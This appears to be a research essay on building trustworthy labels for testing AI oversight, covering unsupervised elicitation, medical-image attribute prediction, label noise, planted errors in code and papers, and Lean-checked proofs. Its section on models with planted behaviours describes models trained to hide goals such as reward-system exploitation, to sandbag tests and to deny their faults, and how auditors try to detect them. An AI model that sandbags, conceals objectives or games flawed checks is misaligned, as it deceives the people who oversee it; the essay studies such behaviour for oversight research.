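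The human figure is less certain than the others. With 100 independent pairs, the 95% confidence interval is 60% ± 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about ten points either way. The interval could be narrower, because 60% seems to be an average over individual judgments. No whole number of pairs out of 48 gives 53.8%, but 129 of 240 judgments does. If the five annotators' mistakes were unrelated, the average would rest on 500 separate judgments and the margin would be about four points. A majority vote would then have been right about 68% of the time, so the group may have been more accurate than its average member.

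Even a human accuracy of 70% would be clearly below the model's. The uncertainty also has little effect on PGR, the share of the gap between the weak score and the ceiling that a method closes, because this method is so close to the ceiling. With the annotators' accuracy as the weak score, PGR is 0.96, and it stays between 0.92 and 0.97 for any human accuracy from 50% to 70%.

Leakage is harder to rule out. The corpus is nearly twenty years older than the experiment, so Llama's training data, which the researchers could not inspect, may include some of the posts, perhaps alongside their authors' profiles. The researchers give several reasons to doubt that memorization explains their results, such as near-random accuracy when they asked the untrained model the questions directly, but that evidence comes from other tasks. Posts published after the model was trained would make a cleaner test.

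### How the method found its labels

The unsupervised method looks for labels with a high score U(D) = α·P(D) − I(D), which rewards mutual predictability, P(D), and penalises logical contradictions, I(D).

To measure mutual predictability, the model reads the labelled pairs as examples in its prompt, with one label left out, and assigns a probability to the missing label. If the other labels follow the authors' gender, the model can use that pattern to predict the missing one confidently, whereas random labels give it no pattern to use.

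Logical consistency adds the rule that a man can't be the more likely author of both posts in a pair. Swapping every label for its opposite wouldn't break this rule, so only the wording of the question and the model's existing associations with it can lead the search to the men's posts instead of the women's.

If a change lowers the score by d, the search keeps it with probability exp(−d/T), where T is a "temperature" that starts at 10 and falls to about 1.3 by step 1,000. With α at its usual starting value of 50, a change that lowers P(D) by 0.1 lowers the score by 5, so the search would keep it 61% of the time at the first step and 2% of the time at step 1,000. Keeping such changes early on helps the search move away from bad starting labels. On a test of common misconceptions, starting from labels that were all wrong reduced accuracy only moderately.

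The consistency rule matters more for some tasks than for others. Removing it lowered accuracy only slightly on the misconceptions test, but on a task that compared chatbot replies, the search without it almost always ended up giving every item the same label. The blog task has the same form as the chatbot task, so the rule is probably essential there too.

The method succeeded on the blogs because gender is a concept that the model readily applies to writing.

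### Traits that specialists can't see

Models had earlier found information in medical images that specialists could not see. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues trained a neural network on photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients. The network could tell men's eyes from women's with an AUC of 0.97. This means that in a version of the blog task with one photograph from a man and one from a woman in place of the two posts, it would identify which was which 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

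Ophthalmologists had not known that a person's sex could be predicted from retinal photographs. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) used software that required no programming to train a model that reached an AUC of 0.93. Judging one photograph at a time, the model was right 86.5% of the time on data like its training data and 78.6% of the time on patients from a specialist eye hospital. Most of the drop came from diseased eyes. Accuracy at the hospital was 85.4% when the centre of the retina was healthy and 69.4% when it was not.

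In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict patients' self-reported race. On chest X-rays from other hospitals, the models' AUC was between 0.91 and 0.98. For evidence of human ability, the study relies on radiologists' widespread belief that they can't recognise race in such images. An oversight test would need to measure that ability directly.

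Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, asked 26 ophthalmologists and 31 other people to identify sex from retinal photographs. Both groups averaged about 50% before a short training session and about 66% afterwards, according to the Djavad Mowafaghian Centre for Brain Health's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference*. A baseline from untrained people can therefore underestimate human ability. If the strong model has learned from labelled examples, at least one human group should be able to learn from them too.

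### What the models used

Delavari and colleagues designed that training session around features they had found using a neural network. They looked at heat maps of the areas that influenced the network's answers and listed 14 possible differences between male and female eyes. Nine appeared in 100 new photographs, and five held up in a further 400. Men's retinas had longer blood vessels with more nodes and branches, their vessels covered more of the upper outer part of the retina, and the area around the optic disc was darker.

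The network may not have relied on these five features, since a heat map shows which areas affect a network's output but not which features it uses there. Much of the signal is probably still unknown, because trained people performed far worse than the best models.

Gichoya and colleagues tried to explain their result by ruling out possible causes. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and diagnoses alone reached at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached 0.65. Models given only one ninth of an X-ray usually did almost as well as models given the whole image. Models also did well on images filtered so heavily that the team's radiologists could no longer tell they were X-rays.

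Later work found that part of the explanation is how hospitals take and process the images. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (Lotter, 2024) showed that these settings affect race prediction, partly because of biases in the original hospital data. For example, if patients of one race are more often X-rayed from a particular direction, the direction becomes a clue to race. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) reviews further evidence, including a study that predicted race using only the number of pixels at each shade of grey.

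Sutariya and Petersen also looked for racial information in models trained to diagnose disease. They froze each model and trained only a new final layer to predict race. On data from a different hospital, the AUC for predicting race was 0.623 with full images and 0.593 with images cropped to the lungs, while diagnostic performance barely changed (0.742 and 0.738). *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), a preprint of the Gichoya study, had reported 0.86 in a similar experiment. Sutariya and Petersen used only frontal X-rays and one image per patient, and took other precautions against bias. These may explain some of the difference, though the studies differ in other ways too.

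A strong model might beat radiologists by recognising a hospital's imaging habits. The labels would still be correct, and the model would still outperform people on those images. But its advantage might disappear when the hospital changes its equipment, and would be little evidence that the model understands anatomy better than people do. The good results at other hospitals show that one hospital's habits can't be the whole explanation, although different hospitals may share some habits.

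### How wrong labels change a score

Suppose a question has two possible answers, a method's true accuracy is a, and a share e of the labels is wrong, regardless of whether the method is right. The method matches the label when both are right or both are wrong, so

observed accuracy = (1 − e)a + e(1 − a) = e + (1 − 2e)a

and therefore

a = (observed accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e)

If 5% of the bloggers' labels are wrong, a perfect method would score 95%. The model's observed accuracy of 80% would mean a true accuracy of 0.75/0.9, or 83.3%, and the annotators' 60% would become 61.1%, so the gap between the two would grow from 20 points to about 22.

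This kind of error has no effect on PGR. Each observed score is e + (1 − 2e) times the true score. When one score is subtracted from another, e disappears, and the factor (1 − 2e) is the same above and below the line:

PGR = (1 − 2e)(method − weak) / [(1 − 2e)(ceiling − weak)] = (method − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

The cancellation applies only to errors in the test labels. If the ceiling model also trains on faulty labels, it may learn less, which lowers the ceiling and inflates PGR.

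The cancellation also fails when label errors coincide with mistakes by the judge, the method or the ceiling model. In every case in the table below, 5% of the labels are wrong, and the true accuracies are 60% for the judge, 75% for the method and 80% for the ceiling model.

| Who makes the same mistakes as the labels | Judge | Method | Ceiling | Observed PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody in particular | 59% | 72.5% | 77% | 0.75 |
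| The judge | 65% | 70% | 75% | 0.50 |
| The method and the ceiling model | 55% | 80% | 85% | 0.83 |

In the second row, the judge gives the wrong answer on every mislabelled item and the two models give the right one, so the judge gains five points and each model loses five. The third row reverses this. A 5% label error rate can therefore move PGR from 0.75 to anywhere between 0.50 and 0.83, depending on which items are mislabelled.

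An experiment by Wen and colleagues shows that the pattern of errors matters in training too. They randomly flipped some labels in a correct set until it was as accurate as the set their method had found. Models trained on the flipped set did substantially worse than models trained on the method's labels. They suspect that the method's labels, including the wrong ones, better fit the model's understanding of the task.

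### Estimating the error rate

A second source for the same fact can reveal how many labels are wrong. If two sources each have error rate e and their errors are independent, they disagree on a share d = 2e(1 − e) of the items, which gives

e = (1 − √(1 − 2d)) / 2

Disagreement on 9.5% of items, for example, implies that each source is wrong 5% of the time. If one source was copied from the other, or the same person supplied both, the errors will coincide and the formula will underestimate the error rate.

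Korot and colleagues took their labels from UK Biobank, a large British health study that had also determined participants' sex genetically, which provided a good check on the labels. The label and the genetic sex disagreed for only one of the 1,287 validation photographs, so labeling errors of this kind could hardly have affected the results. The model's answer for that photograph matched the genetic sex but counted as an error because it differed from the label.

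No such check exists for the bloggers. Someone building a new test could privately ask a sample of authors to confirm their details. This would catch typing errors and some jokes, but not a persona that the author wants to keep up.

### Where records and self-reports go wrong

People misreport things for reasons that may also affect the item itself. A woman who blogs as a man might choose topics and phrases that make her seem male. The gender label on her blog would be wrong, and both the annotators and the model would probably make the same mistake. Their scores would rise because their wrong answers would match the label.

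Record-keeping practices cause other errors. The UK Biobank field that Korot and colleagues used initially came from a central register, but some participants later changed their entries, so it mixes official records with self-reports. Gichoya and colleagues excluded Hispanic patients because data sets recorded them differently. In CheXpert, a public chest X-ray collection in the study, race was unknown for 28% of patients. The accuracy figures therefore describe people with clear classifications in the records, and accuracy might be lower for everyone else.

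Some categories don't fit the people they describe or the question being asked. The blog task has no label for an author who is neither a man nor a woman. Race is a social category, and Gichoya and colleagues note that there is more genetic variation within races than between them. They list their reliance on self-reported race as the study's most important limitation, but also defend it as a strong proxy for racial identity, which is what matters for discrimination. Self-reported race would be a poor answer to a question about ancestry. Test builders can avoid many of these problems by asking only about what the record contains, for example "Which race did this patient report?"

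A model can also score well against correct labels by relying on a stereotype. Suppose every pair in a blog test contains one post about football, and men wrote 80% of those posts. A model that always picks the football post as the man's would be right 80% of the time, but wrong about every woman who writes about football. Its score would match the best result in the real experiment without analyzing how men and women write. To detect this, researchers can pair posts on the same topic, or report accuracy separately for authors who don't fit the stereotype.

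Matching of this kind can exclude most of the data. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025), Delavari and colleagues studied whether diabetes damages men's and women's eyes differently. They matched the two groups for age, ethnicity, disease severity and long-term blood sugar, and removed poor-quality photographs, which left 2,967 of 9,944 images. Their network still identified sex with an AUC of 0.75, so differences in those four traits are unlikely to explain much of the result.

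Privacy is a problem even when every label is correct. Bloggers who filled in a profile did not agree to help measure how well software can infer gender from prose, and a method that draws out this ability could expose people who write anonymously. Wen and colleagues state that they aimed to study an ability the model already had, not to improve it. Records about objects, such as the date of an anonymous pamphlet or the location of a landscape photograph, are often safer and can be just as hard for people to guess.

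Leaving out sensitive labels has a drawback too, because it can hide a model's errors. Banerjee and colleagues warn that if a diagnostic model misclassified Black patients, radiologists could not detect this from the images. A hospital that has recorded patients' race can compare error rates between groups, which is why Gichoya and colleagues recommend including self-reported race in medical data sets where possible.

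### Good tests of elicitation, poor tests of debate

Perceptual tasks suit unsupervised elicitation because the method needs only the model's answers, so nobody has to explain why an eye looks male. A large gap between model and human accuracy also makes it easier to tell whether the method has drawn out the model's ability or just reproduced human guesses.

Debate needs evidence that the judge can check. Suppose two copies of a model argue over whether a retinal photograph shows a man's or a woman's eye, and each claims that the pattern of vessels supports its answer. A judge who sees no difference between male and female eyes can only guess, and will be right about half the time. That would show a limitation of debate on such images, but it would not show how well debate works on a disputed calculation or a faulty program, where the judge has something to check.

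*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect the two methods to have more in common. It argues that debate and Wen and colleagues' algorithm exactly or approximately optimise the same quantity, the joint likelihood of a model's behaviours. But this result is about how a model can improve without labels, and it doesn't help a human judge who can't see what the debaters are talking about.

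The five retinal features that Delavari and colleagues found would make a limited debate possible, because a judge can compare vessel length or the darkness around the optic disc. A test would need a control group that learns the features but reads no debate. Otherwise, the gain from 50% to 66% that came from training alone could be mistaken for an effect of debate.

Other records come with more to argue about.

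| Task | Source of the label | What a debater could point to |
|---|---|---|
| Sex from a retinal photograph | Register or self-report | A few features that a trained judge can check |
| Race from an X-ray | Self-report | Almost nothing that a radiologist can see |
| Gender from a blog post | Self-report | Topics and phrases, many of them stereotypes |
| Location of a photograph | Coordinates stored by the camera | Road signs, plants, buildings, the position of the sun |
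| Outcome of a legal claim | Court file | The facts of the case and the relevant law |

Photo location is probably the best of these for comparing elicitation and debate on the same items. Elicitation can use whatever the model has learned about landscapes, including things it can't put into words. In a debate, one side can point out the language on a shop sign, and the other can reply that the cars are driving on the wrong side of the road for that country. A judge who has never been there can check both claims. Researchers could score photographs with and without such clues separately to measure how much debate depends on them.

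## Provenance, where the answer is known from how an item was made

Someone who makes or alters an item and keeps a record can answer some questions about it with certainty. A programmer who swaps a "less than" for a "greater than" in working code knows where the bug is, even if no reviewer finds it. A developer who trains a model to flatter its users knows what an investigator of that model should report. A website operator who logs which comments came from a language model can tell whether a model wrote any given comment.

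Test builders can produce provenance labels for questions of almost any difficulty. Planting a flaw is often much easier than finding it, so a label can correctly identify a flaw that no expert would notice. But the label covers only what the maker did. Knowing from a log that a model wrote a comment doesn't tell us whether the comment is true, and a judge who recognises the model's style can name the author without evaluating the content.

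### Planted errors

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI used planted bugs to train and test CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques of code. Contractors added subtle bugs to ChatGPT's answers to programming requests and explained each one as if they had caught it in a code review. OpenAI asked them to check that an existing critic missed each bug at least once in three attempts. The researchers also collected bugs that raters had noticed in ordinary ChatGPT answers.

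As a human baseline, contractors with a median of five years' Python experience reviewed the same kind of code. They spent about 50 minutes on each answer and could run the program. ChatGPT and CriticGPT both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did, but also reported more bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who worked from CriticGPT's critiques reported fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT did alone. These models are now old, but the design is still useful because it compares people alone, the critic alone and people working with the critic.

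People miss most planted errors in medical papers too. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes a study in which a journal added nine major errors to reports of three trials and sent them to 607 reviewers. The average reviewer found 2.6 of the nine. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, the average for each paper was no higher than about three.

Recent benchmarks apply the same idea to AI reviewers. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had language models insert errors that undermined a paper's main claims. The best of five models, GPT-5, identified 39.1% of 713 such errors when allowed ten guesses.

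In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. They made three altered copies of each paper and kept an unaltered copy. An altered copy normally contained one faulty citation, one wrong number, one mathematical error and one general inconsistency. Each type of error was subtle in one copy, clear in another and blatant in the third. A subtle numerical error might change a second decimal place, while a blatant one might make percentages add up to more than 100.

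With detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 found 61.3% of the errors in astrophysics and 81.1% in machine learning. The researchers' own system, Skepthical, found 70.6% and 76.7%. Skepthical led in astrophysics partly because it had to read the cited papers. Claude Code, a general-purpose agent, could also download them but never did.

When given one sentence asking for a referee report, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9% of the astrophysics errors and GPT-5.5 found 60.5%. Detailed instructions raised Gemini's score to 37.3% and barely changed GPT-5.5's. In an oversight experiment with Gemini as the judge and GPT-5.5 as the critic, rewriting the judge's prompt could therefore halve the gap between them. Researchers should give the unaided judge good instructions before crediting the critic with an improvement.

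Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first batch was too easy, so Litvak also deleted important information. GPT-5.5 caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors that all the systems missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. A deletion like this leaves no wrong sentence to find, so a reviewer has to know what should be there.

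A reviewer may also notice an error and not mention it. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested systems on 115 papers with one planted error each, and the best system reported 27% of the errors. In some failures, the system had identified the error in its working notes but left it out of the final review. A score based only on the review can't separate these cases from errors the system never noticed.

The location of an error is as useful to know as its existence. Suppose a judge rejects 80 of 100 flawed solutions but can point to the actual flaw in only 50. Up to 30 of the correct verdicts may then have come from suspicion or a mistaken objection. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides five datasets for measuring whether judges find the actual flaw, covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban. Experts marked where the flawed solutions go wrong, so a researcher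 can check whether an honest debater won by exposing the real flaw or by making a bad argument for the right side.

### Errors that authors have admitted

Other test sets use mistakes that authors made by accident and later acknowledged. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) introduce SPOT, a benchmark of 91 such errors from 83 papers. They found candidates in withdrawn preprints and on PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published research, and kept an error only if it was visible in the paper and the paper's authors had acknowledged it. Of these errors, 59 led to corrections and 32 to retractions. OpenAI's o3, the best model they tested, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of the errors it reported matched one in the benchmark.

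Newer systems do much better on at least part of this set. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on 29 errors in equations and proofs from SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of them (55.2%). The Paper Assistant Tool, which divides a paper into parts and spends more computation on the harder parts, found 26 (89.7%).

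The 21% and 90% figures are not directly comparable, because the lower one covers every type of error, including duplicated images, and SPOT's grader was stricter. On equations and proofs across the whole set, o3 had already found 62.6% of the errors when given four attempts. Leakage is also a concern, because Google's tool searches the web to check its reports, and a withdrawal notice may name the error.

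Labels of this kind cover only errors that a person, usually an author or a reader, found and described clearly. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) started with 6,018 preprints that their authors had withdrawn because of critical errors. A language model classified 2,190 of the withdrawal comments as specifying the error clearly. The researchers then removed further cases, such as bugs in code that a reader of the paper couldn't have seen.

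| Test set | Origin of the flaws | Who had to notice them | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese and colleagues, inserted bugs | Contractors edited code | Nobody | Flaws that contractors didn't think of |
| McAleese and colleagues, detected bugs | ChatGPT's own mistakes | A rater | Bugs that raters missed |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | Language models edited papers | Nobody | Flaws outside the four types |
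| Litvak | Edits and deletions | Nobody | Flaws outside a list of 62 categories |
| SPOT | Authors' own mistakes | An author or a reader | Errors that nobody noticed or admitted |

SPOT has a form of the selective labels problem. If a strong model finds an error that every human reader missed, the benchmark counts it as a false alarm. SPOT can still test whether critique helps an ordinary reviewer find in an hour an error that someone else found after months, but it can't show that oversight works on errors that humans can't find.

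AI reviewers may also change which errors remain to be collected. Google offered its tool to authors before two computer science conferences, and the tool reviewed more than 4,700 submissions. In a survey at one of them, the International Conference on Machine Learning, 35.4% of responding authors said the tool had found a substantial gap in their theory. If authors fix what such tools catch, errors the tools miss will make up a larger share of future retractions. A test set built from those retractions would make the same tools look worse than they are.

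### Flags on text that nobody altered

Planted errors can be used to measure how much a reviewer missed, but not whether its other objections are mistaken. Suppose a reviewer flags 150 passages, of which 80 are planted errors, 30 are real errors that nobody planted and 40 are false alarms. If the test counts only planted errors as correct, the reviewer's measured precision is 80/150, or 53%. Its true precision is (80 + 30)/150, or 73%.

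The difference can reverse a ranking. A second reviewer that flags 130 passages, of which 80 are planted errors and 50 are false alarms, has a precision of 62% by either measure. It appears better than the first reviewer if only planted errors are counted as correct, although more of its objections are wrong.

To correct the score, experts have to examine the first reviewer's 70 flags that match no planted error, though a random sample can be enough. If they check 35 and find that 15 are real errors, they can estimate the true precision at 73%, give or take about six points. Precision therefore usually depends on human judgment, unlike the share of planted errors that a reviewer finds.

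Unplanted errors seem to be common. When Zubeldia and colleagues ran Skepthical on their 15 unaltered astrophysics papers, it raised 106 objections. Their checks found only 2.8% of these clearly false and either confirmed the rest or left them as ambiguous. Language models and software did most of the checking, and Skepthical's own mathematics module checked the mathematical objections, which may have favoured Skepthical. Across the leading systems, the checks rejected 30% of mathematical objections in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general objections.

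We also can't assume that most flags are real. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) reports that three models flagged "clear errors" in most of the published articles they were given. A manual check of some of these flags found that some were wrong and others were correct but trivial, such as a missing decimal point.

Answers that a human rater has approved can still have serious flaws. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. In 24% of the cases where CriticGPT reported a problem, a second rater who read the critique substantially lowered the answer's rating because of that problem. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first covers only answers in which CriticGPT reported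 a problem, and its critiques may have swayed some raters.

An oversight test should therefore avoid labelling an unaltered paper "correct". It could instead show the judge two versions of a passage and ask which one contains an added error. Existing errors then appear in both versions and don't affect the label. Someone still has to confirm that the edit made the passage wrong, and Litvak acknowledges only spot-checking the 100 psychology errors.

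### Models with a planted behaviour

The tests so far measure whether a judge can recognise a bad answer, which may not be enough to oversee a model whose individual answers all look acceptable. For example, a model that praises the work of one company's researchers and gives everyone else honest criticism may never write a reply that looks suspicious by itself. To find the bias, an investigator has to compare how the model treats different users.

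Researchers can test this kind of oversight by training a hidden behaviour into a model and asking investigators to find it. The model is the test item, and a description of the behaviour is the label. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier experiments of this type. In one, three of four human teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in its reward system. In the other, a model's replies alone were not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests (sandbagging).

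A human team can audit a model only once, because afterwards the team knows the answer. AuditBench uses AI agents instead, so researchers can repeat the audit with different tools. It contains 56 models, one for each combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of training the behaviour in and two ways of training the model not to confess to it. The behaviours include flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a secret preference for Russia's interests. An agent talks to the model and then lists ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A language model decides whether any guess matches the behaviour that was trained in.

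Agents succeeded in 35.5% of audits by only chatting with the model and in 58.0% with the best tool, which generates many openings for the model to continue as plain text. Some tools lowered the success rate. With one that altered the model's internal activations to make it more honest, success fell to 22.3%, partly because the altered models reported faults they didn't have.

AuditBench's scoring is lenient. An agent can make up to nine wrong guesses and still succeed, and it never has to conclude that a model is hiding nothing, since every model has a planted behaviour. Auditors in practice would have to avoid false accusations and recognise when nothing is hidden, so a more realistic test would penalise wrong guesses and include models with no planted behaviour. Those models may still have faults of their own. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the existing quirks of their starting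 model, and an agent that reports one of them gets no credit.

Training can also fail to plant the intended behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues found that every model they trained showed its behaviour more strongly than the original model did. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) set a stricter standard in advance for 13 AuditBench models. Each had to show the behaviour in more than half of its replies to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than an ordinary model. Only seven passed. For the other six, an auditor who reports nothing unusual may be more accurate than the label.

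### Models that report what they learned

A developer could ask the model itself instead of sending an investigator. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of models with known behaviours. They then trained one small add-on, called an adapter, that made each of these models describe its own behaviour. They hoped the adapter would also work on models with behaviours that were not in its training.

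Agents with the adapter succeeded in 59% of AuditBench audits, compared with 53% for the next-best tool tested. The adapter also worked on models trained to answer harmful requests written in code. The coded training data would have looked harmless or unreadable to anyone inspecting it. A summary of the models' self-descriptions identified the loss of safeguards in 57.8% of runs, although the models never mentioned the code.

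The reports could be accurate but incomplete. One model had learned 52 habits, all serving the goal of getting high scores from a flawed reward system. With the adapter it reported 16 of them, up from two without it, but it never mentioned the goal. It would score much higher on a test that gives credit for any correct habit than on one that requires the underlying objective.

False reports are the larger problem. On two models trained to sandbag, 33.0% of replies with the adapter claimed some form of sandbagging. On comparable models that didn't sandbag, 15.8% did. Suppose one model in 100 sandbags and an auditor relies on a single reply from each. A claim of sandbagging would then be true with probability

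0.01 × 0.33 / (0.01 × 0.33 + 0.99 × 0.158) = 0.02

Asking many times and comparing the rates would help, but a success rate measured only on models with planted behaviours doesn't reveal the problem.

### Planted flaws compared with natural ones

The main objection to planted labels is that planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, or different in kind. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) describes this problem in software security, where injected code may contain odd variable names or steps that don't fit the rest of the program. Errors planted in papers can have a similar weakness. In one example from *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), the researchers changed a speed-up of 2.25 times to 2.5 times in one place but left the original figure in the results. A reader can find that error by comparing the two numbers. An author who had miscalculated the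 speed-up would probably have reported the same wrong figure throughout.

One reply is that good synthetic flaws look real. *SWE-Synth* (2025) asked 11 programmers to say whether bugs came from real projects or from its generator, and they were right only 55% of the time. But the programmers saw each bug next to its fix and an error log, so the result doesn't show that synthetic bugs are as hard to find as real ones.

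*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) and two studies of code provide more direct evidence. The cleanest comparison is in *RTLReviewBench* (2026), which tested 12 models as reviewers of computer hardware designs. Each model reviewed two versions of 42 designs, one with a bug that a language model had made while writing it and one with a small planted change. Across 504 reviews of each kind, the models missed the real bug in 28 (5.6%) and the planted one in nine (1.8%). Ten of the 12 models missed more real bugs than planted ones, probably because a planted change alters one visible symbol, while a language model's own mistake is in code written to look right.

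In OpenAI's experiment, by contrast, the inserted bugs were more severe than the natural ones and harder for people to find. But the natural bugs were all ones that a rater had already caught, which excludes any that were too hard for raters, and OpenAI had told its contractors to make the inserted bugs difficult. The comparison therefore depends on who found the natural flaws and how hard the contractors tried to hide the planted ones.

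The choice between inserted and natural bugs also affected how good the critic looked. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs, but 63% of the time on natural bugs. CriticGPT had trained mostly on inserted bugs, which may explain part of the difference. People had already found the natural bugs, and this may have favoured the human critics, so CriticGPT's true advantage could lie between the two figures.

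Planting a behaviour in a model can leave traces that an auditor finds instead of the behaviour. One AuditBench model gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic. Agents rarely discovered this by chatting with the model, but they succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts when a tool made it write the user's side of the conversation. They succeeded because the model produced users from its training data who said they worked at Anthropic. A model that had picked up a similar bias by accident might not produce such users.

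The way researchers plant the behaviour also affects how often audits succeed. Averaged over all the tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of audits on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents describing the behaviour. They succeeded in 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore recommend testing every tool on several kinds of model. This guards against a tool that exploits one training method, but all 56 models still have deliberately planted behaviours.

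Yoshida and colleagues studied changes that nobody had necessarily intended. They downloaded 213 fine-tuned models from Hugging Face, a public model library, and measured whether each was more or less willing to answer harmful requests than its base model. They then trained adapters to make the models report these changes. On new models and familiar types of request, their best adapter got the direction right 72.6% of the time for models based on Qwen and 60.6% for models based on Gemma, compared with 64.6% and 53.7% for always giving the most common answer. When the types of request were also new, the adapter's lead over that baseline was about eight points for Qwen and one for Gemma.

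These gains are modest, although accuracy understates them somewhat because the adapter could also recognise the less common changes. They are not directly comparable with the AuditBench results because the tasks differ. Nobody planted these changes, so they are more realistic flaws, but their labels lack some of the certainty that makes provenance labels attractive. The researchers had to measure the changes, and they relied on a language model to judge how harmful each reply was.

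Litvak discusses estimating how common each type of error is in real papers and weighting the benchmark accordingly, so that its planted errors better match natural ones. If a reviewer catches 10% of planted errors of some type and finds four real ones in a sample of papers, the sample may contain about 40. The estimate assumes that natural errors are as easy to find as planted ones of the same type, which the hardware results give reason to doubt. It also fails for any type of planted error that the reviewer never catches, because it would require dividing by zero.

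## Proofs checked by machine, executed code and simulations

A computer can produce some labels without human judgment. A proof checker confirms that each step of a formal proof follows from earlier ones, a test suite runs a program on chosen inputs, and a simulation shows what happens after a given move. These methods can settle questions that no expert has answered, but only in the form that someone wrote in code, which may differ from what the researcher had in mind.

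### What a proof checker verifies

Lean, the proof checker most popular among mathematicians, is also a programming language. A Lean file states a theorem and gives a proof in unambiguous notation. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from Lean's axioms and earlier results. De Moura points out in *Lean* (2026) that users can also export a proof and check it with separate software, which protects against bugs in the kernel. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the formal mathematics blog Xena, mentions one such bug.

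Some Lean proofs are incomplete because Lean lets users write "sorry" in place of a missing argument. Users can also add their own axioms, so a tester has to check for both. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that its proof contains no "sorry" and relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

It is harder to check that the formal statement means the same as the informal one. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove that version, so the mistake would come to light, but a mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous because it could go unnoticed.

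In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on about 10,000 problems from five Lean benchmarks and their variants. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, including 398 with machine-checked evidence of a defect. These counts include repeats because the variants share many problems. Some defects came from Lean's arithmetic, where 2 − 3 = 0 for natural numbers and 2/0 = 0. Other problems had contradictory assumptions, from which anything follows, so a system could get credit for proving them without doing the intended mathematics.

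Checking the statement is easier when it uses definitions that people have already reviewed. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, announced in November 2026, has about 17.4 million lines. According to *ProofVMM* (2026), reviewers confirmed that the statement matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's main library, and ran independent checkers on the proof rather than reading every line.

Such a comparison isn't yet possible for the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its Lean statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, many of them not in Mathlib. The Xena post says its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups on the list, and it treats the existence of the proof as the best evidence that the statement is right. That is reasonable because leaving a group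 off the list would make the theorem false, though the theorem might still be true if the list included a group that doesn't belong.

### Labels that no expert could have supplied

In 2026, AI systems began to solve open problems and provide Lean proofs. The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems* reports that all ten solutions came with Lean proofs and together cost about $2,000 in computing. No expert could have labeled these problems beforehand, because nobody knew the answers.

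The largest collection came out in October, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but Xena estimates that for about 38 of 290 results with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper gives a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that Lean had checked every main result, so the error would be the test builder's if they labelled every paper with code as correct.

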